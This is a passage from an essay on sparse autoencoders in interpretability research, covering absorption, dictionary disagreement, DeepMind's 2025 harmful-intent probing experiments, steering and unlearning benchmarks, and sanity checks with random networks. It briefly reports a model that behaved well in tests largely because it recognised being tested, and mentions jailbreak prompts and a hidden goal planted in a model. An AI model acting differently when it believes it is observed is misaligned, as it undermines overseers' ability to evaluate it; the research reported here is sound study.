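This looks like a label error. The description "words beginning with 'coff'" explains why the latent fires on coffins and why suppressing it removes the word. The dictionary doesn't have to change, and an automated labeller could find the better description if someone gave it "coffin" as a test case. But if the latent also fired on "espresso", the new label would fail too, and the problem might be that the latent mixes spelling with meaning.

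Ronge and colleagues raise this problem about another latent, whose label mentions exposure to hazards and influential experiences, but which also fires on "exposure" in photography. They ask whether the latent combines several concepts, the label is wrong, or the steering failed. Here too, a label that just names the word "exposure" would fit the firing pattern they show.

### Splitting and absorption

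Splitting occurs when several latents divide up what looks like one concept. Bricken and colleagues found a latent for base64, which encodes data as strings of letters and digits. In a larger dictionary, three latents replaced it. One fired mostly on letters, another mostly on digits, and the third on strings that encoded ordinary text.

These distinctions are real, so splitting is not obviously an error. The practical risk is that someone switches off one of the three features, sees little change and concludes that the model doesn't use base64. If there is a right dictionary size, splitting is a dictionary error that retraining can fix. Otherwise, the commitment to one dictionary is false.

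Absorption is more troublesome. It occurs when a latent for something specific also carries a more general property, and the latent for the general property stays silent. An invented example shows why training favours it. Suppose a model stores "begins with S" along the direction (1, 0) and "is the word *short*" along (0, 1). Most words beginning with S produce the activation vector (1, 0). The word "short" has both properties, so it produces (1, 1). A correct dictionary has one latent for each property, and on "short" both fire:

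1 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1) = (1, 1)

Another dictionary keeps the latent for S but replaces the one for "short" with a diagonal direction. Now a single latent is enough:

1.41 × (0.71, 0.71) = (1, 1)

Both dictionaries rebuild every vector perfectly. With the penalty weight λ at 0.1, the loss on "short" is 0.20 for the correct dictionary and 0.14 for the other, so training favors the wrong one. A penalty on the number of active latents has the same effect. In the wrong dictionary, the latent for S fires on "sun" and "sand" but not on "short", so someone who relied on it to find words beginning with S would miss "short", although the model has stored its first letter.

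If this model also computes with its two directions, all of the programme's assumptions about models hold for it. It has features, they are sparse directions, and a correct list of them exists. The SAE misses that list because the list is not the sparsest description. More data would not help, because "short" always begins with S and the diagonal latent never produces an error. Sharkey concludes from feature splitting and absorption that sparsity is probably not what these methods should optimise.

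Matryoshka SAEs are the best-known response to absorption. They divide the dictionary into nested sets and train each set to rebuild the activations by itself. Suppose the smallest set in the example contains only the latent for S. If that latent fires on "short", the rebuilt vector is (1, 0) and the squared error is 1, compared with 2 if it doesn't fire. This difference is much larger than the 0.06 by which absorption reduces the penalty, so the nested objective favours the correct dictionary.

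This fixes the flaw in the example and keeps all the commitments about the model, but it means giving up the claim that accuracy and sparsity are enough to find the model's features. Researchers must also choose the sizes of the nested sets, and Lamsiyah and colleagues caution that a hierarchy learned this way need not match the structure of language or the model's circuits.

### Dictionaries that disagree

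Two SAEs trained on the same activations from different random starting points learn partly different dictionaries. This does not by itself show that the latents are artefacts, because a dictionary may be too small to hold every true feature. If a layer has 1,000 equally common and equally strong features, and a dictionary has room for 600, many selections of 600 do equally well. If each run learns one of these selections at random, the two dictionaries will share about 360 latents, or 60 percent, even though every latent in both is a true feature.

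Sparse-autoencoder dictionaries may disagree only because they are too small, in which case larger ones should agree more. If agreement stayed low at every size, it would be harder to believe in a single list of features. Correlated features could cause continued disagreement, because they can support quite different descriptions of the same activations.

One response is to keep only the latents that recur across runs. This gives up on a complete list. Recurrence alone also does not show that a latent is correct, because two runs with the same objective would both learn the diagonal latent for "short". Lamsiyah and colleagues suggest a harder test, which is to match latents across runs and then check whether editing the matched latents has the same effect on the model, with unmatched latents as a control.

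Differences between dictionaries of different sizes are a more serious problem for the programme. Many researchers hoped that a large enough dictionary would contain canonical units, a complete set of features that do not divide any further. Sharkey cites 2025 work by Leask, Bussmann and others that counts against this. Small dictionaries miss features, but the latents in larger ones are not atomic. A latent for Einstein, for example, might be a sum of directions for physicists, Germany and fame. The direction of the diagonal latent for "short" is likewise the sum of two simpler ones.

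Some defenders can hope that a better training objective will produce atomic latents. This keeps the commitment to one dictionary, but they still have to show that it can be done. Others can say that no dictionary size is correct and that users should choose whichever suits their task, much as a biologist may study cells or whole organs. This is reasonable, but it abandons the commitment to one dictionary. A million labels would then describe only one of the possible vocabularies for the model.

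### An edit that works by the wrong route

Researchers often support a label by editing the latent and watching the output. They have to do this carefully, because an SAE never rebuilds activations perfectly. If they replace the activation vector with an edited reconstruction, they also delete whatever the SAE failed to capture, and the output may change for that reason. A cleaner edit adds only the intended change to the original vector:

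$$x' = x + (f_i' - f_i)\,d_i$$

Here *f<sub>i</sub>* is the latent's activation before the edit, *f<sub>i</sub>′* is its activation afterwards, and *d<sub>i</sub>* is its direction. The vector doesn't change if the activation stays the same.

Makelov and colleagues showed in 2024 that even a clean edit can mislead. Lamsiyah and colleagues illustrate the argument with a model that has three activations and adds the last two to get its output. Input A produces the activations (2, 0, 1) and an output of 1, while input B produces (0, 0, 0) and an output of 0. The first activation differs between the inputs but does not affect the output. The second could affect the output but is zero for both inputs. Only the third accounts for the difference in output.

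Suppose a researcher studies the diagonal direction (0.71, 0.71, 0), which lies halfway between the first two activations. They measure how far A extends along it and set B to the same value along it. B becomes (1, 1, 0) and its output rises to 1, the same as A's. The direction distinguishes A from B, and copying A's value into B changes the output as predicted. But the third activation, which the model normally uses, is still zero in B. The edit took information from an activation the model ignores and put it into one that is normally inactive.

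Copying the activations one at a time exposes the problem. Copying the first or the second leaves B's output at 0, and copying the third raises it to 1. In this model the fault is a dictionary error, because a correct direction exists and the diagonal is a different one. Neither a label score nor an ordinary steering experiment would catch this error. If most latents in real dictionaries had it, the claim that models compute with them would be false.

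Lamsiyah and colleagues do not suggest that every trained SAE fails in this way. Testing the components separately can rule the problem out for a particular latent. These tests improve the evidence without changing the dictionary, but they take more work in a large model, because researchers must first find which directions the later layers ignore. Someone who only wants to control the output can skip the tests, because the edit does change the answer and control doesn't depend on the claim that the model computes with the latent.

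### When repairs become a bad sign

Defenders have an answer in each of these cases, and critics may feel that they always will. The philosopher Lakatos (1973), in *Science and Pseudoscience*, thought this was normal. He described a research programme as a "hard core" of central claims surrounded by a "protective belt" of adjustable assumptions. When a planet strayed from its predicted path, Newtonians kept the law of gravitation and checked their assumptions about the atmosphere, or calculated where an unknown planet might be.

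Lakatos judged a research programme by whether it still predicts new facts, not by how many problems it has left unsolved. He called programmes that do so progressive. For example, Halley used Newton's theory to predict the return of a comet seventy-two years ahead, and it came back. In a degenerating programme, people adjust the theory only to fit facts they already know.

For SAEs, the five commitments are the hard core, and the size of the dictionary and the form of the penalty belong to the belt. Some repairs to the belt are harmless. For example, the original penalty makes latents fire too weakly, which is called shrinkage. If the correct activation is 2 and the penalty weight λ is 0.1, the loss (2 − *a*)² + 0.1*a* is lowest when *a* is 1.95. Researchers fixed this without giving up any of the commitments, by determining whether a latent fires separately from how strongly it fires.

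The programme has also had successes of the kind Lakatos wanted. The superposition hypothesis implied that meaningful directions would exist even where single neurons had no clear meaning, and in 2023 SAEs found some. More recently, researchers have linked latents to quantities in a reinforcement learning algorithm that a language model appeared to carry out within its prompt. Others have used latents to predict, before any further training, how well a model will apply what it learns to new subjects. These findings are new, but the five commitments did not predict them the way Newton's theory predicted the comet.

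By contrast, Matryoshka SAEs and SAEs with multidimensional features are responses to known defects. Multidimensional features also mean giving up the claim that every feature is a single direction. The record is mixed by Lakatos's standard, and he advised patience with young programmes because some take decades to succeed. He also held that there is "no refutation without a better theory", so by his standard critics need a rival theory.

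Sharkey and his colleagues are developing a possible alternative called parameter decomposition. It splits a model's weights into parts, whereas an SAE splits the model's activations. The parts must add up exactly to the original weights, each should be simple, and as few as possible should be necessary for any given input. Sharkey calls these parts mechanisms and defines a feature as a property of the input that activates a mechanism. Because the mechanisms must add up to the original weights, he expects less feature splitting and absorption, and no mechanism can be missing altogether.

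In June 2025 Sharkey described parameter decomposition as not scalable or robust enough to show this in practice. Shai replied that it sounded like the existing paradigm with parameters in place of activations. Sharkey agreed that it keeps most of the ideas behind SAEs. It still looks for separate parts, only a few of which matter at a time, but it treats computations as more basic than features. Another commenter asked what would happen if the method explained many small parts and left one large part that nobody understood.

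## Google DeepMind's 2025 tests and the replies to them

Parameter decomposition was still too immature to replace sparse autoencoders (SAEs), but researchers could test whether SAEs were useful. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had spent much of 2024 working on SAEs and had built the Gemma Scope collection. In 2025 the team tried SAEs on a practical task, found that a much simpler method did better, and cut back its SAE research. This result is the best-known evidence for premise 2 of the critics' argument, that the assumptions behind the dictionary are in serious doubt.

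### Why the team wanted a practical task

In a post about the work, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues started from the problem that nobody has a list of a language model's true features to compare an SAE's dictionary with. They were sure that SAEs find far more structure than chance would produce. But when they typed an arbitrary sentence into Neuronpedia, the latents that fired often lacked a clear explanation. They also doubted that a single correct set of concepts exists.

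They decided that this might not matter, because an approximate picture of a model could be enough to debug it or to catch it deceiving people. But they argued that if SAEs are ever going to help with tasks that hard, SAEs should already make something new possible. So they looked for a downstream task, meaning one that people can state and score without mentioning interpretability. It had to have objective scores, matter to people outside the field and give SAEs a plausible advantage. They chose detecting harmful intent in requests to a chatbot, including kinds of request missing from the training data.

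The usual tool for this is a linear probe, which assigns a weight to each entry of the activation vector. Smith and colleagues distinguished three kinds of pattern a probe can pick up. Noise is specific to the training examples and stops mattering once there are enough of them. The true signal holds in all data, while spurious correlations hold throughout the original data but fail elsewhere. For example, all the harmful examples might come from one website with its own formatting.

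The team expected SAEs to help probes avoid spurious correlations. They assumed that harmful intent is a fairly simple combination of concepts such as danger and violence, and that SAEs would have one latent or a small group of latents for each concept. A probe limited to a few latents would then have to rely on these concepts, while an ordinary probe has thousands of weights that can fit incidental formatting.

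### The experiment

The team used the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. Harmful requests came from HarmBench, a public collection, and harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. To make the task harder, they added jailbreaks to some harmful requests. A jailbreak is text designed to make a model comply with a request it would normally refuse. They also turned some harmful requests into harmless ones, for example by asking only how many words the request contained. A jailbroken request was still labeled harmful even if the model complied.

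This gave 4,046 training examples and 1,014 for validation. Another 3,850 examples tested how well the probes generalised out of distribution, to data unlike the training set. These examples came from other sources, including a set of prompts that look toxic but are harmless, and they contained jailbreaks and harmless rewordings that the team had held back from training. Where jailbreaks differed in strength, the team trained on the weaker ones.

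The team scored each probe by its AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training and validation data and about 0.999 out of distribution. Single latents did much worse and could not fit even the training data. Probes with around 20 latents fitted it and did almost perfectly on new examples of the same kind. However, they did distinctly worse than the linear probe out of distribution, where the team had predicted they would do better.

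The Gemma Scope SAEs had not been trained on the chat model's own replies, which might explain why they did worse than the linear probe. The team therefore fine-tuned them on chat data and also trained new ones from scratch. Each approach closed about half the gap to the linear probe. Adding the probe's prompts to the fine-tuning data made no clear difference to the probes, nor did re-initialising some of the latents before fine-tuning. Re-initialising latents did lower the label scores, even though the resulting SAEs still made better probes than the originals. This weakly suggests that label scores are an unreliable guide to which SAE is more useful, although the new latents may have had too little training.

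The team also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction of each activation vector. These probes could use everything the SAE had preserved, with no limit on the number of latents. With the original Gemma Scope SAE, the score fell by 0.002 on new examples of the familiar kind and by 0.048 out of distribution, where the share of prompt pairs ranked wrongly rose from about one in a thousand to about one in twenty. The SAE had discarded information that mattered mainly for unfamiliar prompts. Fine-tuning the SAE reduced the out-of-distribution drop only to 0.039.

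### A question mark in the data

SAEs did help the team find flaws in its datasets. While looking for the latents that best separated HarmBench from Alpaca, the team noticed one that seemed to fire on question marks. Only Alpaca contained questions, while all the harmful examples were instructions, so a probe could have done well by classifying every question as harmless. The team found other formatting differences, such as prompts that ended in brackets, and removed them before comparing the probes.

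This makes the comparison somewhat unfair to SAEs. Without the corrections, the linear probe might have learned the same accidental patterns and generalised less well. Smith and colleagues acknowledged this and were not sure they would ever have noticed the question marks using linear probes alone, but they thought simpler methods could probably have found the flaws with more time.

### What the team decided

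Smith and colleagues wrote that they were "deprioritising fundamental SAE research for the moment", and that SAEs would "remain a tool in our toolkit". They thought SAEs were unlikely to transform interpretability and suspected that the field had invested too much in them, but they did not think SAEs were useless or that everyone should stop working on them.

The team also offered several explanations for the failure. One is that harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few of the model's concepts, because it depends on what people consider harmful. SAEs would then be a poor tool for this job even if all five commitments of the SAE programme were true. But they found it odd that a linear probe would generalise so well if the concept were that fuzzy.

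Alternatively, the model may have suitable concepts that the SAE missed or learned badly, so a sparse probe has to approximate them with other latents. This is a dictionary error if better training can correct it, but a foundational error if no amount of training for accuracy and sparsity can, because the assumption of a single dictionary would then be false.

The SAE might also represent spurious clues just as well as relevant ones. A latent for question marks can be as genuine as a latent for violence, and nothing in the probe's training favors the relevant one. Researchers could read the labels and remove irrelevant latents, although the team had already done something similar by cleaning the data. The team guessed that several of these explanations were true at once.

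The team called the probing results disheartening but said that those results alone would not have made it change direction. It also cited known defects such as absorption and a series of negative results on other tasks.

### More than a hundred other datasets

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested probes on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as judging whether a headline made the front page or whether one sentence implies another. They asked whether adding SAE probes would help a practitioner who already has five standard kinds of probe. For each task, they picked the method that did best on validation data, then measured it on separate test data. This keeps SAEs from gaining an unfair advantage, because someone who tries many SAEs and reports the one with the best test score will sometimes win by luck.

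With plenty of balanced training data, the procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. SAE probes did not help when training data were scarce or when one answer was much rarer than the other. They also had no advantage over ordinary linear probes when some training labels were wrong. On eight tasks where the test data differed systematically from the training data, linear probes generally did better.

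One latent, for example, seemed to fire on mentions of living rooms and identified English sentences containing "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the sentences into French, its score fell to 0.64 because it did not fire on the French phrase at all. An explainer given only English passages would have had no evidence that its label should mention the restriction to English.

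An earlier Anthropic study had found a slight advantage for SAE probes on one biology-related task. Kantamneni and colleagues partly reproduced this result by using each latent's highest activation anywhere in the prompt, instead of only its activation on the last token. This raised the share of datasets on which SAE probes won from 2.2 to 19.6 percent. The share fell to 8.7 percent when the researchers also gave the ordinary probes a good way to combine information from several tokens.

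The study also weakens the claim that SAEs are especially good at finding flaws in data. One latent fired on ungrammatical sentences, including many labelled correct in CoLA, a collection of grammaticality judgments. Three language models judged a sample of 1,000 sentences, and their majority vote disagreed with about a quarter of CoLA's labels. An ordinary probe flagged the same kind of mislabelled sentence, though the SAE latent kept some advantage because it was considerably more accurate on those sentences. In another dataset, for telling human writing from ChatGPT's, a punctuation latent showed that the AI texts more often ended in a full stop. The researchers could also find this with an ordinary probe, by running it over 2.8 million tokens of other text and checking where it responded most strongly.

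Kantamneni and colleagues also compared eight SAE designs, from the original to Matryoshka SAEs. Newer designs did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant. They presented their study as one data point, not as a general rejection of SAEs. The study is not fully independent of the DeepMind experiment, since Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, who leads DeepMind's interpretability team, worked on both.

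### Steering and unlearning

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from Stanford, compared SAEs with other methods at detecting 500 concepts in text and at steering a model to write about them. The concepts came from the automatic labels on Gemma Scope latents. For each concept, a language model generated example texts, and the supervised methods trained on 144 of them. A judge model gave each steered answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the user's instruction and reading fluently. The overall steering score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, so a 0 on any one makes the overall score 0.

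| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |
| SAE latent chosen by its automatic label | 0.695 | 0.165 |

Difference in means is a very simple method that subtracts the average activation vector on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it, and uses the resulting direction. It beat SAEs on both tasks, though SAEs were better than linear probes at steering.

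The SAE rows in the table show that much of the failure at detection was due to the labels. When Wu and colleagues chose a latent by its label, it detected the concept poorly, scoring 0.695. When they instead used examples to find the best latent for the same concept, the score rose to 0.917. They also partly blamed automatic labelling for the poor results. Still, 0.917 is hardly better than the score from counting words, and choosing better latents did not improve steering.

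*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) is a partial rebuttal. Jørgensen and Hansen labelled latents using tags, such as "baseball", that people had put on posts in eleven Stack Exchange forums. They kept the latents whose firing matched a tag most closely and chose a steering strength for each one. For several forums, SAE steering then came close to the AxBench score for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains relatively few parameters, but remained below prompting. This shows that some Gemma Scope latents steer well, but not that most do, because the method kept at most 50 matches per forum and depends on human tags for concepts people already know about. Jørgensen and Hansen recommend SAEs more for research than for everyday use because they regard steering as a controlled way of damaging a model.

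Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, tried using SAEs to make two small Gemma models forget hazardous biology while remaining good at everything else. To be reasonably sure that a model knew an answer, they tested only questions it answered correctly in all 24 possible orders of the four answer choices. Setting a relevant latent to zero had no noticeable effect, but forcing it to a negative value whenever it fired made the model give wrong answers. Doing this with 10 to 20 latents removed a significant share of the knowledge. An existing fine-tuning method removed about as much and did less harm to answers on unrelated subjects, although the SAE method did less harm to the model's predictions of ordinary web text.

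Setting latents to zero had no effect, which is awkward for the SAE programme. If the model answers a question by using the quantity that a latent represents, removing that quantity should make the answer worse, though the model may have had the same information elsewhere. Setting latents to a large negative value puts the activations in a state that rarely occurs naturally, so its effect is weak evidence about the model's usual computation. When Farrell and colleagues substituted random directions from the same dictionary, unlearning became much worse in one model and no worse in the other. Researchers have kept trying to use SAEs for unlearning, in *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) and *Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder* (September 2026).

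SAEs scored poorly in *CLaS-Bench* (2026), the benchmark for controlling the language in which a model answers, and bad labels cannot explain the result because the SAE method used no labels. The method computed the average difference between two languages across all latents, rather than selecting individual ones, and shifted the model's activations accordingly. Its average score was 42.3, half that of the same idea applied to raw activations. Asking the model in English to use the other language scored 67.7, and a method that adjusted selected neurons, the units that SAEs were supposed to improve on, scored 80.1.

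The SAE scores ranged from 85.4 for Chinese to 6.1 for Tibetan. Japanese scored only 10.0, compared with 84.6 using raw activations. *CLaS-Bench* proposes two possible explanations: poor coverage of some languages in the SAEs' training data, which fits this variation, and reconstruction error. The method was also limited to the five layers for which SAEs were available. SAEs have sometimes controlled language better than this. *CLaS-Bench* cites work by Chou and others in which changing a single latent produced the desired language up to 90 percent of the time.

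### Marks and Nanda on what the tests measure

Sam Marks, an Anthropic researcher who had used SAEs in several applied projects, disagreed with how the DeepMind team interpreted its probing experiment. The team treated it as a test of whether SAEs represent concepts crisply and break activations down completely. Marks replied that even a perfect dictionary, with understandable latents and nothing missing, might not give sparse probes much of an advantage. In his view, the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts. Such classifiers may not generalise better, whether or not SAEs work well, and Marks thought there had never been a strong reason to expect that they would in this case.

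The disagreement depends on how likely a good dictionary was to pass the test. Suppose someone is 50 percent confident that a dictionary captures the model's concepts. They think sparse probes would win 70 percent of the time if it does and 20 percent of the time if it doesn't. After seeing sparse probes lose, they should be 27 percent confident. Someone closer to Marks might lower the first estimate from 70 to 25 percent. Their confidence should then fall only from 50 to 48 percent.

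Smith and colleagues partly came to accept this view. They wrote that in hindsight they were much less sure that even the best possible SAE should beat a linear probe out of distribution. Kantamneni and colleagues also accepted that true features might help a probe only a little.

Nanda replied to Marks that the probing experiment was only one of his reasons for changing his mind. SAEs had also failed at several other tasks and turned out to have many defects, and most of their successes seemed narrow or contrived. He thought that if SAEs were as good as people had hoped, it should not be this hard to find uses for them. He would have been content if SAEs had come close to the linear probe, but the large gap suggested to him that they had failed to find the right concepts, either because harmful intent isn't one of the model's concepts or because the SAEs were bad.

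Nanda can answer Marks's objection better with the probes on reconstructions than with the sparse probes. The objection is about limiting a classifier to a few concepts, and the probes on reconstructions had no such limit. They did worse because the SAE had lost information that a linear probe could use. This is direct evidence that the dictionary was incomplete, although it doesn't show whether a better dictionary could recover the missing information.

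Marks agreed that poor reconstruction should lower people's opinion of SAEs in particular. But he thought that when simple baselines beat SAEs, it often showed that people need interpretability less than its researchers had believed. A linear probe used only as a classifier explains nothing about the model. If it is good enough for the task, that counts against every method whose main advantage is understanding, including any that might replace SAEs.

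### Fancy clustering

Another participant compared SAEs to clustering algorithms, which sort data into groups that are often informative, though nobody assumes these are the groups that produced the data. On this view, SAEs help make partial sense of activations and generate hypotheses, but they do not discover the directions that a model really uses.

Marks largely agreed and said he had already been treating SAEs that way. He thought that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, vague and approximate interpretability should be useful now. He recognised that many others had hoped for enumerative safety, which means listing everything a model represents accurately enough to confirm that none of it is dangerous. He said that people who supported SAEs for that reason did need to revise their views substantially.

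Marks and the DeepMind researchers still differed over what SAEs are for. Marks attributed only about 35 percent of interpretability's value to discovering unexpected problems. He thought most of it lay in controlling how a model reaches its answers when no data can isolate the part that needs changing. His example was a classifier that predicts people's occupations from their biographies and has learned to use gender as a clue. Marks and others had stopped it from using gender by finding and switching off the latents related to gender, without any examples that separated gender from occupation. Deleting gendered words from the text was later found to work well too. Marks concluded that the task was easier than he had thought, but he still believed that harder problems of this kind would need interpretability. One sceptic in the discussion doubted that such problems would arise in practice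 if people put as much effort into collecting data as into interpretability.

If SAEs are a form of clustering, then premise 2 matters less, but a million labels become a million suggestions that still need checking.

### The pragmatic turn

In December 2025 the DeepMind team extended its conclusions about SAEs to its research as a whole, announcing in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had given up on completely reverse-engineering models. The team said it would instead work on problems relevant to the safety of advanced AI, measure progress on concrete tasks and try the simplest methods first.

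The team thought it had slowed itself down considerably by comparing SAEs in its earlier work on how accurately they rebuilt activations at a given level of sparsity. Nobody knew how small the reconstruction error had to be for a dictionary to be good enough for any particular purpose. The error also showed no sign of disappearing, and larger SAEs kept finding concepts that smaller ones had left out, which suggested to the team that the error was not merely interference from superposition.

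Google DeepMind's main example of the new approach involved Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had stopped misbehaving in Anthropic's existing tests, largely because it had become better at recognising when it was being tested. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a direction associated with this awareness from the model's activations, and the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8 percent. The direction that worked best came from a single pair of contrasting prompts. Directions from SAEs did no better, although Google DeepMind would earlier have predicted that SAEs would make abstract concepts like this one easier to steer.

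Google DeepMind still described SAEs as a powerful tool for discovering things that nobody had thought to look for. For example, researchers studying why models make up facts came across latents that fire on the names of people and things the model knows about. Amplifying these latents could make the model refuse simple questions or invent answers to questions it would otherwise have declined. The researchers had not been looking for anything related to refusal, so the effect was a real test of their interpretation of the latents. SAEs also helped people find a goal that other researchers had hidden in a model, though searching the training data by meaning was a good alternative. A related method showed that a model plans ahead.

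SAEs have had fewer successes on tasks with a known target. They did better than the alternatives at stopping a model from writing regular expressions, a notation for text patterns, when labelled examples were scarce. SAE-based classifiers also seemed better than other methods at detecting personal information, except when the data were only in English. The team advised using SAEs for exploration and building a dataset once it is clear what to study.

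The turn to pragmatism also has critics. A commenter on *a pragmatic vision for interpretability* objected that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their theories would be useful, and that demanding results within ten years may steer people away from fundamental discoveries. Another replied that nearly all progress comes from modest steps. *the pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that research survives if it beats a baseline, whether or not it produces understanding. This matters for the dispute about foundations because a team that drops every method that loses to a linear probe may never learn why those methods failed to beat it.

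Google DeepMind kept producing SAEs. It announced Gemma Scope 2 on 22 December 2025, the same month it changed direction. At Anthropic, Lindsey's team also kept SAEs among its tools. According to Google DeepMind, that team investigates a question by trying out latents, probes and steering until it finds something interesting, then looks for a task to confirm it.

### From a failed task to a false assumption

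Of the five commitments, the tests count most against the fourth, that training for accuracy and sparsity produces one dictionary that captures the model's features. The useful directions were in the activations, but the SAEs failed to isolate them or lost part of them. Two results fit the commitment that features are directions. A linear probe detected harmful intent almost perfectly, and adding one direction to a model's activations was usually enough to change the language of its answers. However, a direction found this way could also be a mixture of many concepts.

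Success on these tasks would not have proved the commitments either. A clustering algorithm not designed to find a model's true variables could also have detected the question marks in Alpaca.

Kantamneni and colleagues suggest repeating the probing tests on models trained to play board games, where researchers have a much better idea of the true features. This would help settle the argument between Marks and Nanda. If sparse probes built on those features still lose to ordinary linear probes, Marks is right and the DeepMind result is weak evidence about dictionaries. If the sparse probes win easily, an SAE that had found Gemma's features should probably have won too.

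## Whether label scores can reveal a wrong dictionary

Probing and steering tests need a task and labelled examples, so researchers run them on a few dictionaries at a time. Label scores are available for every labelled latent, and they guide the automation. According to premise 3 of the critics' argument, these scores cannot show that the assumptions behind the dictionary are false.

A score can reveal an error only if the error changes the score. A thermometer stuck at 37 degrees gives the right reading for every healthy patient but can't detect a fever. Researchers can test whether label scores have the same defect by using a null control, which means computing the scores in a case where something is known to be missing.

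### Networks that have learned nothing

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues applied the whole method to networks with random weights. They compared trained Pythia language models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters with several random versions of each. One version had the model's weights from before training. In others, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers with the same mean and variance. They trained SAEs on each network and had Llama 3.1 70B label 100 latents from each SAE. They graded the labels mainly by fuzzing, in which a language model judges whether the marked tokens in a passage fit the label.

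In the largest model, the scores for the random networks overlapped with those for the trained one. The pipeline could still produce low scores, however. A language model normally represents each token by a fixed vector at its input. When the researchers instead gave the trained network a fresh random vector for every token, the label scores fell almost to chance.

So the average label score for this model would have been much the same if the model had never been trained. The result is weaker for small models. Random versions of the smallest Pythia models scored noticeably lower than the trained ones, and Bricken and colleagues found in 2023 that label scores could distinguish a trained one-layer network from a random one.

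A random network can score well because it still receives real text. The word "stop" always enters as the same vector, and the random weights scramble that vector in a consistent way. A latent can therefore fire only on "stop", and the label "the word 'stop'" will be correct. So a good score doesn't show that the network has learned anything.

Heap and colleagues also suggest a more general explanation, that text is already a sparse mixture of features and random weights preserve it. To see this for a single weight matrix, suppose the input is *x* = *Dz*, where *z* lists the strengths of the features, most of them zero, and the columns of *D* are their directions. Multiplying by a random matrix *W* gives *Wx* = (*WD*)*z*, which has the same sparse features in new directions, so an SAE could still find them. Random networks may also create sparsity. When the researchers passed unstructured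 noise through a small random network, its outputs were almost as easy to describe sparsely as its outputs for sparse data. They did not determine which explanation matters more.

A different measure, the entropy of each latent's activation across tokens, did separate the networks. Entropy is 0 bits if the latent fires on only one token and 3 bits if it fires equally on eight. In the trained networks, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract things. In the random networks, it was generally lower and did not rise in this way. But high entropy alone is not a sign of quality, because the network that received noise also had high entropy. A latent looks like something the network learned only if it has both high entropy and a good label.

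Heap and colleagues do not deny that SAEs can find something of interest in trained networks. Other researchers found that SAEs extract considerably more meaningful structure from trained chess-playing models than from random ones. An average label score can fail to show the difference between learned and random structure, even when that difference is large.

### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained model and randomised parts of the SAE instead. They trained ordinary SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 latents each, and three restricted versions:

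- *Frozen decoder:* every latent keeps a random direction throughout training.
- *Soft-frozen decoder:* directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
- *Frozen encoder:* the weights that determine when a latent fires stay random, and training adjusts only the firing thresholds and the directions.

GPT-4o mini then labelled 200 latents from each SAE and used the labels to sort 100 passages per latent. The labels scored an average of 0.90 for the ordinary SAE and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one. The restricted SAEs even had latents for fairly abstract concepts, such as future events and deadlines.

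The table gives the other results for one SAE design at layer 12. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces. The probing test uses the single latent that best predicts a concept, and guessing scores 0.5. In the editing test, researchers try to change one fact without changing others, for example by making the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that Parisians speak French.

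| SAE | Explained variance | Probing with one latent | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues say that their restricted SAEs "match" the ordinary ones, which is a little too strong. In 30 comparisons across two models and several layers, the ordinary SAE explained significantly more variance in all 30, and was significantly better at probing in 21 and at editing in 20. Still, the gaps in probing are small for a comparison between learned and random directions.

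The soft-frozen SAE's normally trained encoder helps explain its label scores, because a label describes when a latent fires, and that depends on the encoder. When the researchers randomised the encoder, only about 30 percent of the latents scored above 0.7. Label scores therefore responded to random firing patterns but hardly changed when the directions were restricted. This matters because researchers use the directions to steer a model and to reason about what later layers receive.

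The soft-frozen directions are also not very random. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of about 0.6 to something the model has learned, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, while two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The fully frozen decoder is a cleaner control, and it did much worse at reconstruction and editing. Its probing score remained close to the ordinary SAE's, probably because, as Korznikov and colleagues point out, some of its tens of thousands of latents will match almost any concept by chance.

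Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial data made from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Four SAE designs each explained about 71 percent of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features, nearly all of them common ones, and the fourth recovered 43 percent. An SAE can therefore reconstruct its data well with a mostly wrong dictionary. But the features in this data really were sparse directions, so these errors are no evidence against the assumptions behind SAEs. Korznikov and colleagues present their work as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs and "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

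In 2023, Cunningham and colleagues found that labels for SAE latents scored higher than labels for the baselines they tried, even when they graded the labels only on randomly chosen text. Scores on random text were much lower than scores that included the most strongly activating passages.

### An average that hides the working latents

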